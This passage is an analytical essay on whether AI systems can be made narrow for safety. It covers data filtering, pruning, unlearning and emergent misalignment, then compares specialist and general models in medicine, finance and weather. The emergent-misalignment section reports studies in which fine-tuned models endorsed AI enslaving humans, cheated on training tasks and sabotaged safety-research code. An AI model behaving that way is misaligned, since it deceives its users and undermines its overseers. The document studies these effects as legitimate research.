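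For many tasks, people can supply the understanding that a narrow system lacks. A storm model returns a forecast, and officials who know the coast decide whom to evacuate. A hospital could give its electricity system a list of circuits it must not touch, drawn up by staff who know what is in its freezers. This works as long as someone can foresee the side effects and write them down. An assistant that runs a busy office will meet situations that nobody listed, and a system with little knowledge outside its task may well be more dangerous there than a general one.

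## Whether a strong system can be made narrow

The safety case for narrow AI assumes that developers can leave an ability out and still get a strong system. A storm model meets this condition easily because its developers trained it only on weather. The condition is harder to meet for abilities that have so far come mainly from foundation models, such as writing good software or working through a patient's history. A developer who wants one of these abilities without the others can try to stop the others from forming, remove them after training, or leave them in place and control their use.

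### Training on narrow data alone

The most direct route is to train a new network only on data from one domain, such as weather records or protein structures. This fails when the domain has too little data, or when its data do not cover the simpler skills that the target skill depends on.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied the problem of missing simpler skills with an artificial task based on parity, which is 1 if a group of binary digits (bits) contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. Suppose the input is 1 0 1 1 0 0. One subtask is to find the parity of the first three bits, 1 0 1, which is 0 because they contain two ones. Another is to find the parity of the last three, 1 0 0, which is 1. The composite task is to find the parity of all six bits, which is 1 because they contain three ones. A network that can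 already do both subtasks has a shortcut, because the parity of their two answers, 0 and 1, is also the parity of all six bits.

The real experiment had 64 such bits and four subtasks, each using a different set of four bits. The composite task used all 16 of those bits. Extra control bits indicated which task to do, but the network had to learn from labelled examples which bits mattered. Learning the composite task in one step is very hard because a rule that uses 15 of the right 16 bits is correct only half the time, the same as guessing, so training gives no signal that the network is close. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose the four bits for a subtask.

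The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four subtasks and the composite task. Within two billion samples, 27 of them learned the composite task, typically needing no more than 200 million. They trained another 40 on the composite task alone, and none learned it within two billion samples. These networks had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output). Networks with one hidden layer learned the composite task less often, in 19 of 40 runs, and much more slowly. This fits the explanation that the first layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them.

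Michaud and colleagues suggest that similar effects may partly explain why large general models do so well at narrow jobs. But they call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that developers can train a self-driving car without a broad collection of text. Another reason for caution is that the successful networks learned only from relevant data, since every extra subtask was a component of the composite task. The equivalent for a medical model would be training on chemistry, statistics and plain English, but not Roman history. However, nobody has a full list of the components of diagnosis or programming, so a developer may find it easiest to include everything.

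### Filtering the pretraining data

Filtering removes one dangerous subject from the broad mix of data before training begins. This produces a general model with a gap in its knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning things that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. To filter the data, they flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used a classifier to choose which of those to discard. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about biological threats and no worse on unrelated tests.

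The gap also lasted when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about the subject. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models given existing protective treatments after ordinary training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. The models were also small by today's standards, and a much larger one might be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

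Subjects overlap, so a single document may contain both knowledge a filter should remove and knowledge it should keep. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for something dangerous. For the same loss of medical ability, this did less damage to other abilities than discarding whole documents. Token filtering also worked better as models grew. For the largest models they trained, reaching a given level on medical text took about 7,000 times as much computing power as without the filter. Even these models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, but the trend is encouraging because larger models might have learned more from whatever the filter missed.

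Filters also make mistakes, and in trillions of tokens even a low error rate lets a lot through. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a method that confines unwanted knowledge to a reserved part of the network instead of excluding it. Examples labelled as unwanted change only the weights in that part, and the researchers set those weights to zero at the end of training. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unwanted examples that the labelling missed tend to affect mainly that part too. In small models trained on Wikipedia with some wrong labels, the method gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing knowledge of biology and keeping everything else.

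All this work concerns subjects that are easy to recognise in a text. A classifier can learn to detect virology, but persuasion and planning appear in novels, emails, court records and most other human writing, and a developer who removed all of it would have little left to train on. Filtering is therefore much better suited to preventing misuse of specialist knowledge than to preventing loss of control, which probably depends on abilities like persuasion and planning.

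### Pruning a general model

Pruning starts with a trained general model and deletes the parts that the target task does not need. The developer hopes to get a smaller model that keeps one skill and loses the others. This works cleanly only if different skills occupy different parts of the network.

In a further experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks and tried to keep one family's composite task while removing the other's. They scored each neuron by how much removing it changed the error on the wanted task, then deleted neurons starting with the lowest scores. Accuracy on the wanted task fell quickly, but some further training often restored it. The researchers could often recover some of the unwanted task too, because the two tasks were entangled in the same neurons. The degree of entanglement varied with the network's random starting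 point, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted task.

To separate the skills better, they trained the network further on the wanted task with a penalty, known as the group lasso, before pruning it. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_N}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)\big] + \lambda \sum_{g \in G} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

The first term is the average error $L$ of the network $f$, with weights $\theta$, on examples $(x,y)$ of the wanted task, $\mathcal{D}_N$. The second term is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. $G$ is the set of all groups of weights, where each group $g$ contains the weights into and out of one neuron. A neuron with just two weights, 3 and 4, adds $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$ to the sum.

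The square root helps remove whole neurons. Without it, the penalty would be a sum of squares, which almost vanishes for small weights, so training would leave many neurons faintly active. With the square root, reducing a group's size from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the penalty as much as reducing it from 5 to 4.9. Training therefore keeps shrinking a neuron's weights, all the way to zero if they contribute too little to the wanted task. In the parity networks, this let the researchers prune more heavily, and they could no longer recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

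They then used more natural data, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and made the narrow task recognising only the even ones. They compared pruning a large general network with training a small one from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. Each method had to reach 97% accuracy. Pruning gave smaller networks for the same amount of data, and the other methods could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

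Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and trained what was left to predict the next token in Python code. Reaching a given error at a given model size took much less data this way than by training from scratch or distilling a larger Llama model. The comparison doesn't count Meta's original training of Llama, so it shows that pruning is efficient for someone who already has a general model.

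Another finding makes pruning look less useful for safety. When the researchers deleted components of the language model at random, it did about as well after a moderate amount of further training as when they chose the components by score. The scores apparently did not identify a separate set of "Python neurons", and further training could make up for almost any deletion. So even if pruning is a good way to make a small Python model, it may not be a good way to remove the model's knowledge of chemistry. Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit and Python models outside their target domains, so the experiments don't show how much else those models could still do. They also note that their pruning method was simple and that a better one might separate skills more cleanly.

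Whether a strong system can be made narrow depends partly on what general ability consists of, which is unsettled. If a foundation model is a large collection of task-specific circuits, developers should in principle be able to move the ones they want into a smaller model. If its ability comes mostly from one unified algorithm, then, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, it could be hard to build a narrow system that is as strong as a general one. The parity networks had separable skills because the researchers had designed the tasks to be separate. The random-pruning result shows that Python skill is spread widely through a language model, which is compatible with either explanation.

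### Distillation and unlearning

In distillation, a developer runs a general "teacher" model on examples from one domain and trains a smaller "student" to match its outputs. These outputs contain more information than plain labels. For a smudged digit, the teacher might give 70% to a 4 and 25% to a 9, which reflects how the two shapes resemble each other. A student that starts from random weights and sees only one domain has little chance to learn unrelated skills. It also starts without what the general model has learned, which may be why distillation needed more data than pruning in Michaud and colleagues' tests.

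Traits can nevertheless pass from teacher to student through data that never mentions them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers, and the copy came to prefer owls too. This did not generally happen when teacher and student came from different base models. A developer who wants to keep something out of a distilled model would therefore do better not to start it from the teacher's base model.

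In unlearning, the developer trains the general model further until it does badly on an unwanted subject and about as well as before on everything else. This costs far less than training a new model, but the knowledge may still be in the weights even when the model's answers no longer show it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this by trying to recover facts without teaching them again, and recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

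Combining the two methods gives better results. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model to suppress a skill and then distilled it into a student. Because the student learned only from the teacher's outputs, it picked up the teacher's behavior but not the hidden skill. In one version, the student started as a partly scrambled copy of the teacher. It resisted relearning the skill as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and training it took 60–80% as much computing power. That is still a lot of computing power for a frontier model, and a developer would have to repeat the process for each new model.

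### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Companies that want a specialized model usually fine-tune a general one on material such as legal contracts or radiology reports, which makes it better at that work. It may become somewhat worse at other tasks, but the training is not designed to remove abilities. A model fine-tuned on contracts can probably still answer most of the chemistry questions it could answer before.

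Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves in unrelated domains. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as recommending dangerous acts or arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

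Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code alone did not cause the result. Models fine-tuned on the same flawed code also did not become misaligned when the user in the examples had requested it for a computer security class. The misalignment seems to have come from the assistant deceiving someone in the original examples. The model apparently learned to act like that kind of assistant in general.

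Later studies found the effect with other kinds of data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) traced the effect partly to a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. They restored good behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples.

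The researchers in these experiments chose the bad data on purpose. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training process where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time.

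A hospital that fine-tunes a model on sound radiology reports has no particular reason to expect these problems. But a developer may not notice that a narrow dataset rewards cheating or careless advice, and tests confined to radiology could miss the consequences. Fine-tuning can make a model good at one job, but the model is still a general system and can go wrong in ways that extend beyond that job.

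### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft is the largest company to endorse something like narrow AI. An agreement with OpenAI had barred it from doing its own AGI research and limited the size of the models it could train (Fortune, 2025). A revised agreement, announced in October 2025, freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. In November, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a superintelligence team. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes the goal as systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have real restrictions on their autonomy. He expects a series of superintelligences for particular domains to be easier to align and contain than an unbounded one.

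The main example is Microsoft's medical diagnostic system. Suleyman writes that it reached 85% on the case challenges that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes, while "human doctors max out at about 20%". The figures come from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), in which Nori, Daswani and colleagues turned 304 of the journal's cases into an interactive test. The system or doctor starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the findings, and another grades the diagnosis against the published answer.

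The doctors' 20% was an average, and the best scored 41%. All 21 were generalists, and they worked on 56 of the cases. They could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, partly because the answers to the cases are online. In practice, a generalist would send many of these patients to a specialist. The journal also selects its cases for difficulty, and none of the patients is healthy, so the study could not measure how often the system finds disease where there is none. The result is impressive, but comparing the system with a hospital team would be fairer than comparing it with a lone generalist who has no reference books.

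Microsoft's orchestrator is a set of instructions that makes one general language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches costs and one checks the work for errors. Nori and colleagues did not change the model's weights. They got the 85.5% with o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, by running several such panels and combining their answers. With a short, plain prompt and no orchestrator, o3 scored 78.6%.

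Microsoft published a newer version of the study in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system scored 83% on the journal cases, against 36% for doctors who could consult textbooks and online references and 22% for doctors who could not. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. The cases were still simulated, and the doctors worked alone.

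*Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives scores for several general models with and without the orchestrator. The table below shows these scores and Nori and colleagues' earlier results for o3, all on the journal's difficult cases.

| General model | Alone | With the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% (85.5% with several panels) |
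| OpenAI GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% |

The orchestrator helps, sometimes a lot, and with GPT-5 it also cut the estimated cost of diagnosis by about $3,000 per case, from roughly $8,400. But most of the skill comes from the general models. GPT-5 on its own scored more than twice as high as doctors with reference books, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on the emergency cases with or without the orchestrator. Nori and colleagues attribute the performance to breadth, writing that frontier models "combine the generalist's range with specialists' depth".

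So Suleyman's leading example of a domain-specific system is a general system with a narrow job. It is only allowed to ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, and these limits are useful. But the expectation that such systems will be easier to contain has to depend on limits to their actions and autonomy, because nothing has reduced their knowledge.

Microsoft's other plans are mixed in the same way. Suleyman's essay also promises everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act, be productive and feel supported, which sounds about as general as a product can be. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the page announcing the October results, has a model menu that includes both a transcription model, whose job is fairly narrow, and a general reasoning model for complex problems. *Microsoft AI CEO* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Suleyman had called the company's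 latest models building blocks for superintelligence in a June interview. According to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), the superintelligence team is building its own frontier models and tuning them for particular industries, so the general model comes first.

Microsoft has made its medical programme more ambitious. Сизов reports that the company now defines medical superintelligence as the ability to outperform the best human-led health systems in reasoning and coordination at every stage of care. It plans to test its current system outside simulations in a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who agree will use the system alongside their normal treatment, and researchers will compare its advice with that of the patients' doctors.

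Microsoft is also developing a healthcare foundation model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, for release in 2027. The Mayo Clinic calls it "purpose-built for healthcare" and contrasts it with general-purpose models, saying that medicine needs deep clinical context, an understanding of patients over time, strict governance and testing in real use. All of these can be added to a model without leaving any ability out. If the developers start from a broad language model, they will get a medical specialist that still knows a great deal about other subjects. If they train mainly on clinical records, the model's knowledge could be narrow, but it might then lack some of the range that Nori and colleagues credit for the diagnostic results.

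### Restricting access to one general model

The remaining option is to leave the general model intact and control who can use which of its abilities. Anthropic did this again in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which, like the 5.1 pair, share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is the public version and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

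Both Fable 5.2 and Microsoft's diagnostic system are general models with added limits. Microsoft's instructions specify the one job its system should do, while Anthropic's safeguards specify a few things Fable 5.2 should not help with and leave the rest open. In both cases, the model's knowledge remains broad.

Restricting access has advantages over removal. One expensive training run can serve both the public and a vaccine laboratory, and the developer can tighten or relax the limits within days. A developer who filters virology out of the pretraining data must retrain the model to restore that knowledge for the laboratory. But restricting access is safe only if the safeguards work every time and the weights stay in the developer's hands. If someone stole the weights of Fable 5.2, they would also have those of Mythos 5.2.

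Localised knowledge might eventually offer a compromise. A developer could keep the reserved part of the network in the version for vetted laboratories and delete it from the version for everyone else. One training run would produce two models that differ in what they know as well as what they will answer. Shilov and colleagues have shown this kind of removal only in small models and for subjects that are fairly easy to label. It would be much harder for cybersecurity, where the useful and harmful skills are largely the same.

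## Specialists and generalists compared on the same task

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that leaving abilities out of a system for safety does not sacrifice performance, because a system devoted to one task should beat one that spreads its resources over many. In their example, an AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. They base this on a theorem about learning, the harm that unrelated tasks can do to each other during training, and the difficulty of planning in an unrestricted world.

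### The No Free Lunch theorem

David Wolpert published the first No Free Lunch theorems in the 1990s. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a compact version for classification, the job of attaching labels to inputs. Let $X$ be a finite set of inputs, $Y$ a finite set of labels, and $f$ a function that gives each input its true label. A learning algorithm $A$ sees the true labels of some inputs, $X_m$, and guesses the others. Its loss $L_A(f, X_m)$ is the share of those guesses that are wrong. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of all functions from $X$ to $Y$. Then for every algorithm and every choice of training inputs,

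$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{f \in \mathcal{M}} L_A(f, X_m) = \frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}$$

where the bars mean the number of members in a set. With two labels the average loss is 1/2, the same as for coin flips.

An example with three days of weather shows why. The inputs are Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and each is labelled wet or dry. An algorithm is given the labels for the first two days and must predict Wednesday's. The table lists all eight possible functions and the results of two opposite rules.

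| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Guess "same as Tuesday" | Guess "opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Wet | Wet | Right | Wrong |
| Wet | Wet | Dry | Wrong | Right |
| Wet | Dry | Wet | Wrong | Right |
| Wet | Dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |
| Dry | Wet | Wet | Right | Wrong |
| Dry | Wet | Dry | Wrong | Right |
| Dry | Dry | Wet | Wrong | Right |
| Dry | Dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |

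Each rule is right for exactly four functions, and no rule can do better. The functions come in pairs that agree on Monday and Tuesday but differ on Wednesday, so a guess that is right for one function in a pair is wrong for the other.

Goldfeder and colleagues correctly infer that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem. But under the theorem, a specialist has no advantage over a generalist, since a rule designed for weather also averages one half over the eight functions. The rule does better on real weather because wet days tend to follow wet days. If 70% of days repeat the previous day's weather, predicting "same as yesterday" is right 70% of the time, and predicting the opposite is right 30% of the time.

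The uniform average describes the world poorly. Lattimore and Hutter note that under it, after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would still be as likely as a blue one. They prove that an algorithm can beat one half if simpler functions get more weight, although they call this result "extremely weak". Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add evidence that real datasets share much simple structure. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images and fed them to networks designed for vision. The networks learned useful patterns, even though the tables looked nothing like pictures. So one type of network can learn many subjects, but this doesn't show whether a single trained model should cover them all.

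Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the uniform average is a mathematical tool and not a claim about reality. He also warns that showing that the world is non-uniform is not enough to determine which algorithm to use. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on, and only evidence about those problems can establish how good the match is.

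### Shared skills and limited budgets

Goldfeder and colleagues give a second version of the argument that doesn't need the theorem. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task's share shrinks towards zero. This assumes that the tasks have nothing in common.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of training and five tasks that all require reading English, which takes 10 units to learn. A specialist given all 100 units has 90 left for its one task after learning to read. A general system has 18 left for each of the five tasks, so the specialist gets five times as much training on its task. But if the developer wants all five tasks done and trains five specialists, each gets 20 units and has only 10 left after learning to read. With $B$ units of training, $n$ tasks and $s$ units needed for the shared skill, the general system has $(B-s)/n$ units for each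 task and each separate specialist has $B/n - s$.

The comparison depends on whether the data and computing power are for one task or many. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay on an internet forum, predicts that 1,000 narrow networks would outperform one AGI given equal data and computing power. Shared skills help a general system most under those conditions, so the prediction looks safe only if the 1,000 tasks have very little in common.

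Training on several tasks can also make a model worse at some of them, which is called negative transfer. The tasks may compete for the same weights, or training on one may undo what the model learned from another. *ATLAS* (2025) measured how much 38 languages helped or interfered with one another in training. It also modelled the "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages makes a model worse at each of them because its capacity is limited. Its formula estimates how much larger the model and its training data must be to accommodate more languages. In this case, at least, developers can reduce the loss by increasing both.

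Robotics shows the same pattern. In 2023 Open X-Embodiment, a project led by Google DeepMind with many academic laboratories, pooled recordings from 22 types of robot. The researchers retrained a small control network, RT-1, on a mixture of these recordings. In laboratories with little data of their own, it succeeded about 50% more often on average than the methods those laboratories had been using. On Google's own robot, which already had plenty of data, training on the mixture lowered RT-1's success on a set of familiar skills from 92% to 73%. A far larger network that had also learned from web text and images reached 91% on those skills after training on the mixture. On skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings, the mixture raised the larger network's success from 27% to 76%. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could transfer skills from a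 two-armed robot to a humanoid.

The remaining reason Goldfeder and colleagues give is planning. A situation described by $n$ yes-or-no facts has up to $2^n$ states, so 100 facts allow about $10^{30}$, far more than any computer could check one by one. Planning programs can often take shortcuts, but in the worst case the problem quickly becomes too hard to solve in practice. A specialist can avoid much of this search by ignoring most of the world. A general system can do the same, provided it recognises which facts matter to the job. Narrow domains also have hard worst cases, such as finding the best routes for a large fleet of lorries.

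### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known argument against building specialist knowledge into AI. Over 70 years, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a field into programs. This helped at first, but progress then stalled, and simpler methods that could use more computing power overtook these programs. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

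Goldfeder and colleagues accept all this, but reply that a system that predicts protein structure will still gain from concentrating on proteins, even as its developers need to know less and less about them. Sutton's own examples support them. Deep Blue, for instance, used search, a general method, only to play chess. Sutton's lesson is about how to build a system and doesn't settle how many tasks it should have.

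They also argue that a combined protein-and-laundry system could match the specialists only by specialising internally, as models that route each input to a subset of their weights already do. That is a large concession, because a general model that specialises internally can still be sold as one product that does both jobs. The internal divisions also may not closely resemble human professions. When Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious link between the topic of a text and the parts of the network that processed it.

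### Proteins and hurricanes

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 contest to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, AlphaFold 2 had a typical error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold 3 (2024) extended the approach to proteins bound to DNA, drugs and other molecules. AlphaFold and the specialised systems that followed it still lead the field.

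Google DeepMind's hurricane model has had similar success. By early September 2026, its track forecasts were beating the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by as much as 30% five days ahead, according to Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. In October, it predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models pointed towards Louisiana, as Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

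The model's lead did not extend to storm strength, where it only matched the official forecast, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than both. Its predictions also jump between runs. The centre's forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials have to plan evacuations around the forecast, so the 30% partly reflects a difference in aims. Being narrow also doesn't guarantee quality. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model was so poor on storm strength that, Lowry writes, simple averages from past storms would have done better.

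The hurricane model is also broader than the specialists it replaced. Forecasters had used coarse global models for a storm's track and detailed local ones for its strength. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a single model that predicts both, trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. Its three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Training on ordinary weather everywhere seems to help the model predict rare storms, which is transfer within a domain.

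However, the hurricane model was compared with other weather models and human forecasters, and AlphaFold with other protein programs, so neither case compares a specialist with a foundation model. Both show how well a specialist can perform, but they are only indirect evidence that greater breadth would have hurt its performance.

### Olympiad mathematics and finance

Specialist and general systems are more closely matched in mathematics. Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three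 days. At the 2025 Olympiad, a version of the company's general Gemini model solved five of the six problems and scored 35, a gold-medal result. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the students' time limit of two 4.5-hour sessions.

The scores make the general system's gain look clearer than it is, because the problems were different, a year of progress separated the two entries, and Google DeepMind had given Gemini a collection of good solutions and some tips for olympiad problems. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, a specialised system that writes proofs in Lean, also proved five of the 2025 problems, though it finished one of them after the deadline. AlphaProof was not purely narrow, since it was built on a pretrained language model. The general model did remove the need for people to prepare the input, and general models have since been used for research mathematics.

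In finance, the specialist model led only briefly. In March 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights, and slightly over half of its training text was financial. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared its published results with those of GPT-4, which had no special financial training. On a set of linked questions about figures in company reports, GPT-4 answered 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. Small models fine-tuned for one job still did better at some tasks, such as identifying relationships between companies and people named in a text.

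Developers can also build specialists from general models. Fin-R1, a 2025 example, is a general model with 7 billion weights fine-tuned on financial reasoning. It scored 85 on the same kind of linked questions, while DeepSeek-R1, a general model almost a hundred times its size, scored 82. Averaged over all the financial tests, however, Fin-R1 was about three points behind. Much of its training material was reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, so part of the specialist's skill came from the larger general model.

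### Medicine

In medicine, too, a general model soon overtook a specialised one. In 2023, Google's specialised Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) recounts that Microsoft researchers reached 90.2% later that year using GPT-4 with careful prompting and no further medical training. General models were still ahead on *LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark designed to exclude questions that might have appeared in models' training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%.

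The result is different for images. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes MedGemma, which Google made by training its small Gemma 3 models further on medical text and images. The table compares the 27-billion-weight versions of MedGemma with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model from 2025.

| Task | MedGemma | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
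|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the retina | 75.3 | 27.7 |
| Tissue slides | 71.6 | 42.7 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 49.9 | 37.0 |
| Skin conditions | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| Licensing-exam questions (MedQA) | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| Harder text questions (MedXpertQA) | 25.7 | 43.1 |

The X-ray scores account for both missed findings and false alarms, and the rest are percentages of correct answers. MedGemma had an advantage on the retina, tissue and skin images, because its developers had trained it on other images from the same collections. It still scored higher on the X-rays, although that collection was new to it. The clearest evidence that specialised training helps is a comparison with the Gemma 3 model of the same size, which scored only 20.3% on the retina photographs. Newer general models may well have narrowed these gaps.

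Results on text tasks are also mixed. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma did better than nearly all the general models at telling specific disorders apart, but scored 81.7% on management plans and 87.7% on sequences of questions, where the best general models reached about 96%. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found most medical models no better than several general ones, but cautioned that this does not prove medical training useless, because the models also differed in age, size and overall ability. The same caution applies to most of the comparisons in medicine and finance, since specialist models are usually built on smaller or older models than the ones they are compared with.

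The most heated dispute is over OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' clinical questions and cites its sources. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reported that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed it. The company demanded a retraction. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, it alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a rival product and had not disclosed this, while Oermann stood by the study and its disclosures.

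Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) then found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by about 25 percentage points on accuracy and about 39 on the quality of sources. GPT-5.5 came last on every measure, perhaps partly because its answers were usually shorter. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors, and only about 1% of those contacted completed it. The researchers also did little to tailor the prompts for the general models.

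The two studies also used different questions. Oermann's team took theirs from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, and Feng and colleagues took theirs from doctors' queries to OpenEvidence, so each type of system won on questions from its own users. Doctors may well take different problems to each tool. Adam Rodman, a doctor who studies medical AI, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a hard case. In Feng and colleagues' study, the winning margin on accuracy shrank to 14 points on questions from an independent benchmark, which suggests that the source of the questions mattered but did not explain the whole result.

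Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems on Chinese-language material. The two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 (0.563) and OpenEvidence (0.449), scored highest, but the general model Kimi-K3 was just behind OpenEvidence at 0.446. OpenEvidence came first on real laboratory reports and seventh on standard scenarios. Some of the marks on the laboratory reports were for naming a supporting source, which presumably helps a tool built to cite its sources. Zhao and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about medical systems as a class from two examples.

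When these medical products outperform general models, the result only partly supports the case for narrow AI. MedGemma, like other fine-tuned models, keeps most of the general abilities of the model it came from, and an assistant that can discuss any branch of medicine in fluent English has a wide range compared with a storm model.

### What separates the cases

The type of data seems to matter most. Specialists lead in protein structure and weather, where the data are sequences, shapes and grids of measurements. General models have done best on exam questions, financial reports and olympiad problems, which resemble the text they learned from. The exception among the medical images fits this explanation, since the web probably has many more labelled photographs of skin than of retinas. The amount of data also matters. Weather records alone are enough to train a strong model, while most robotics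 laboratories have so little data that they benefit from adding data from other laboratories' robots.

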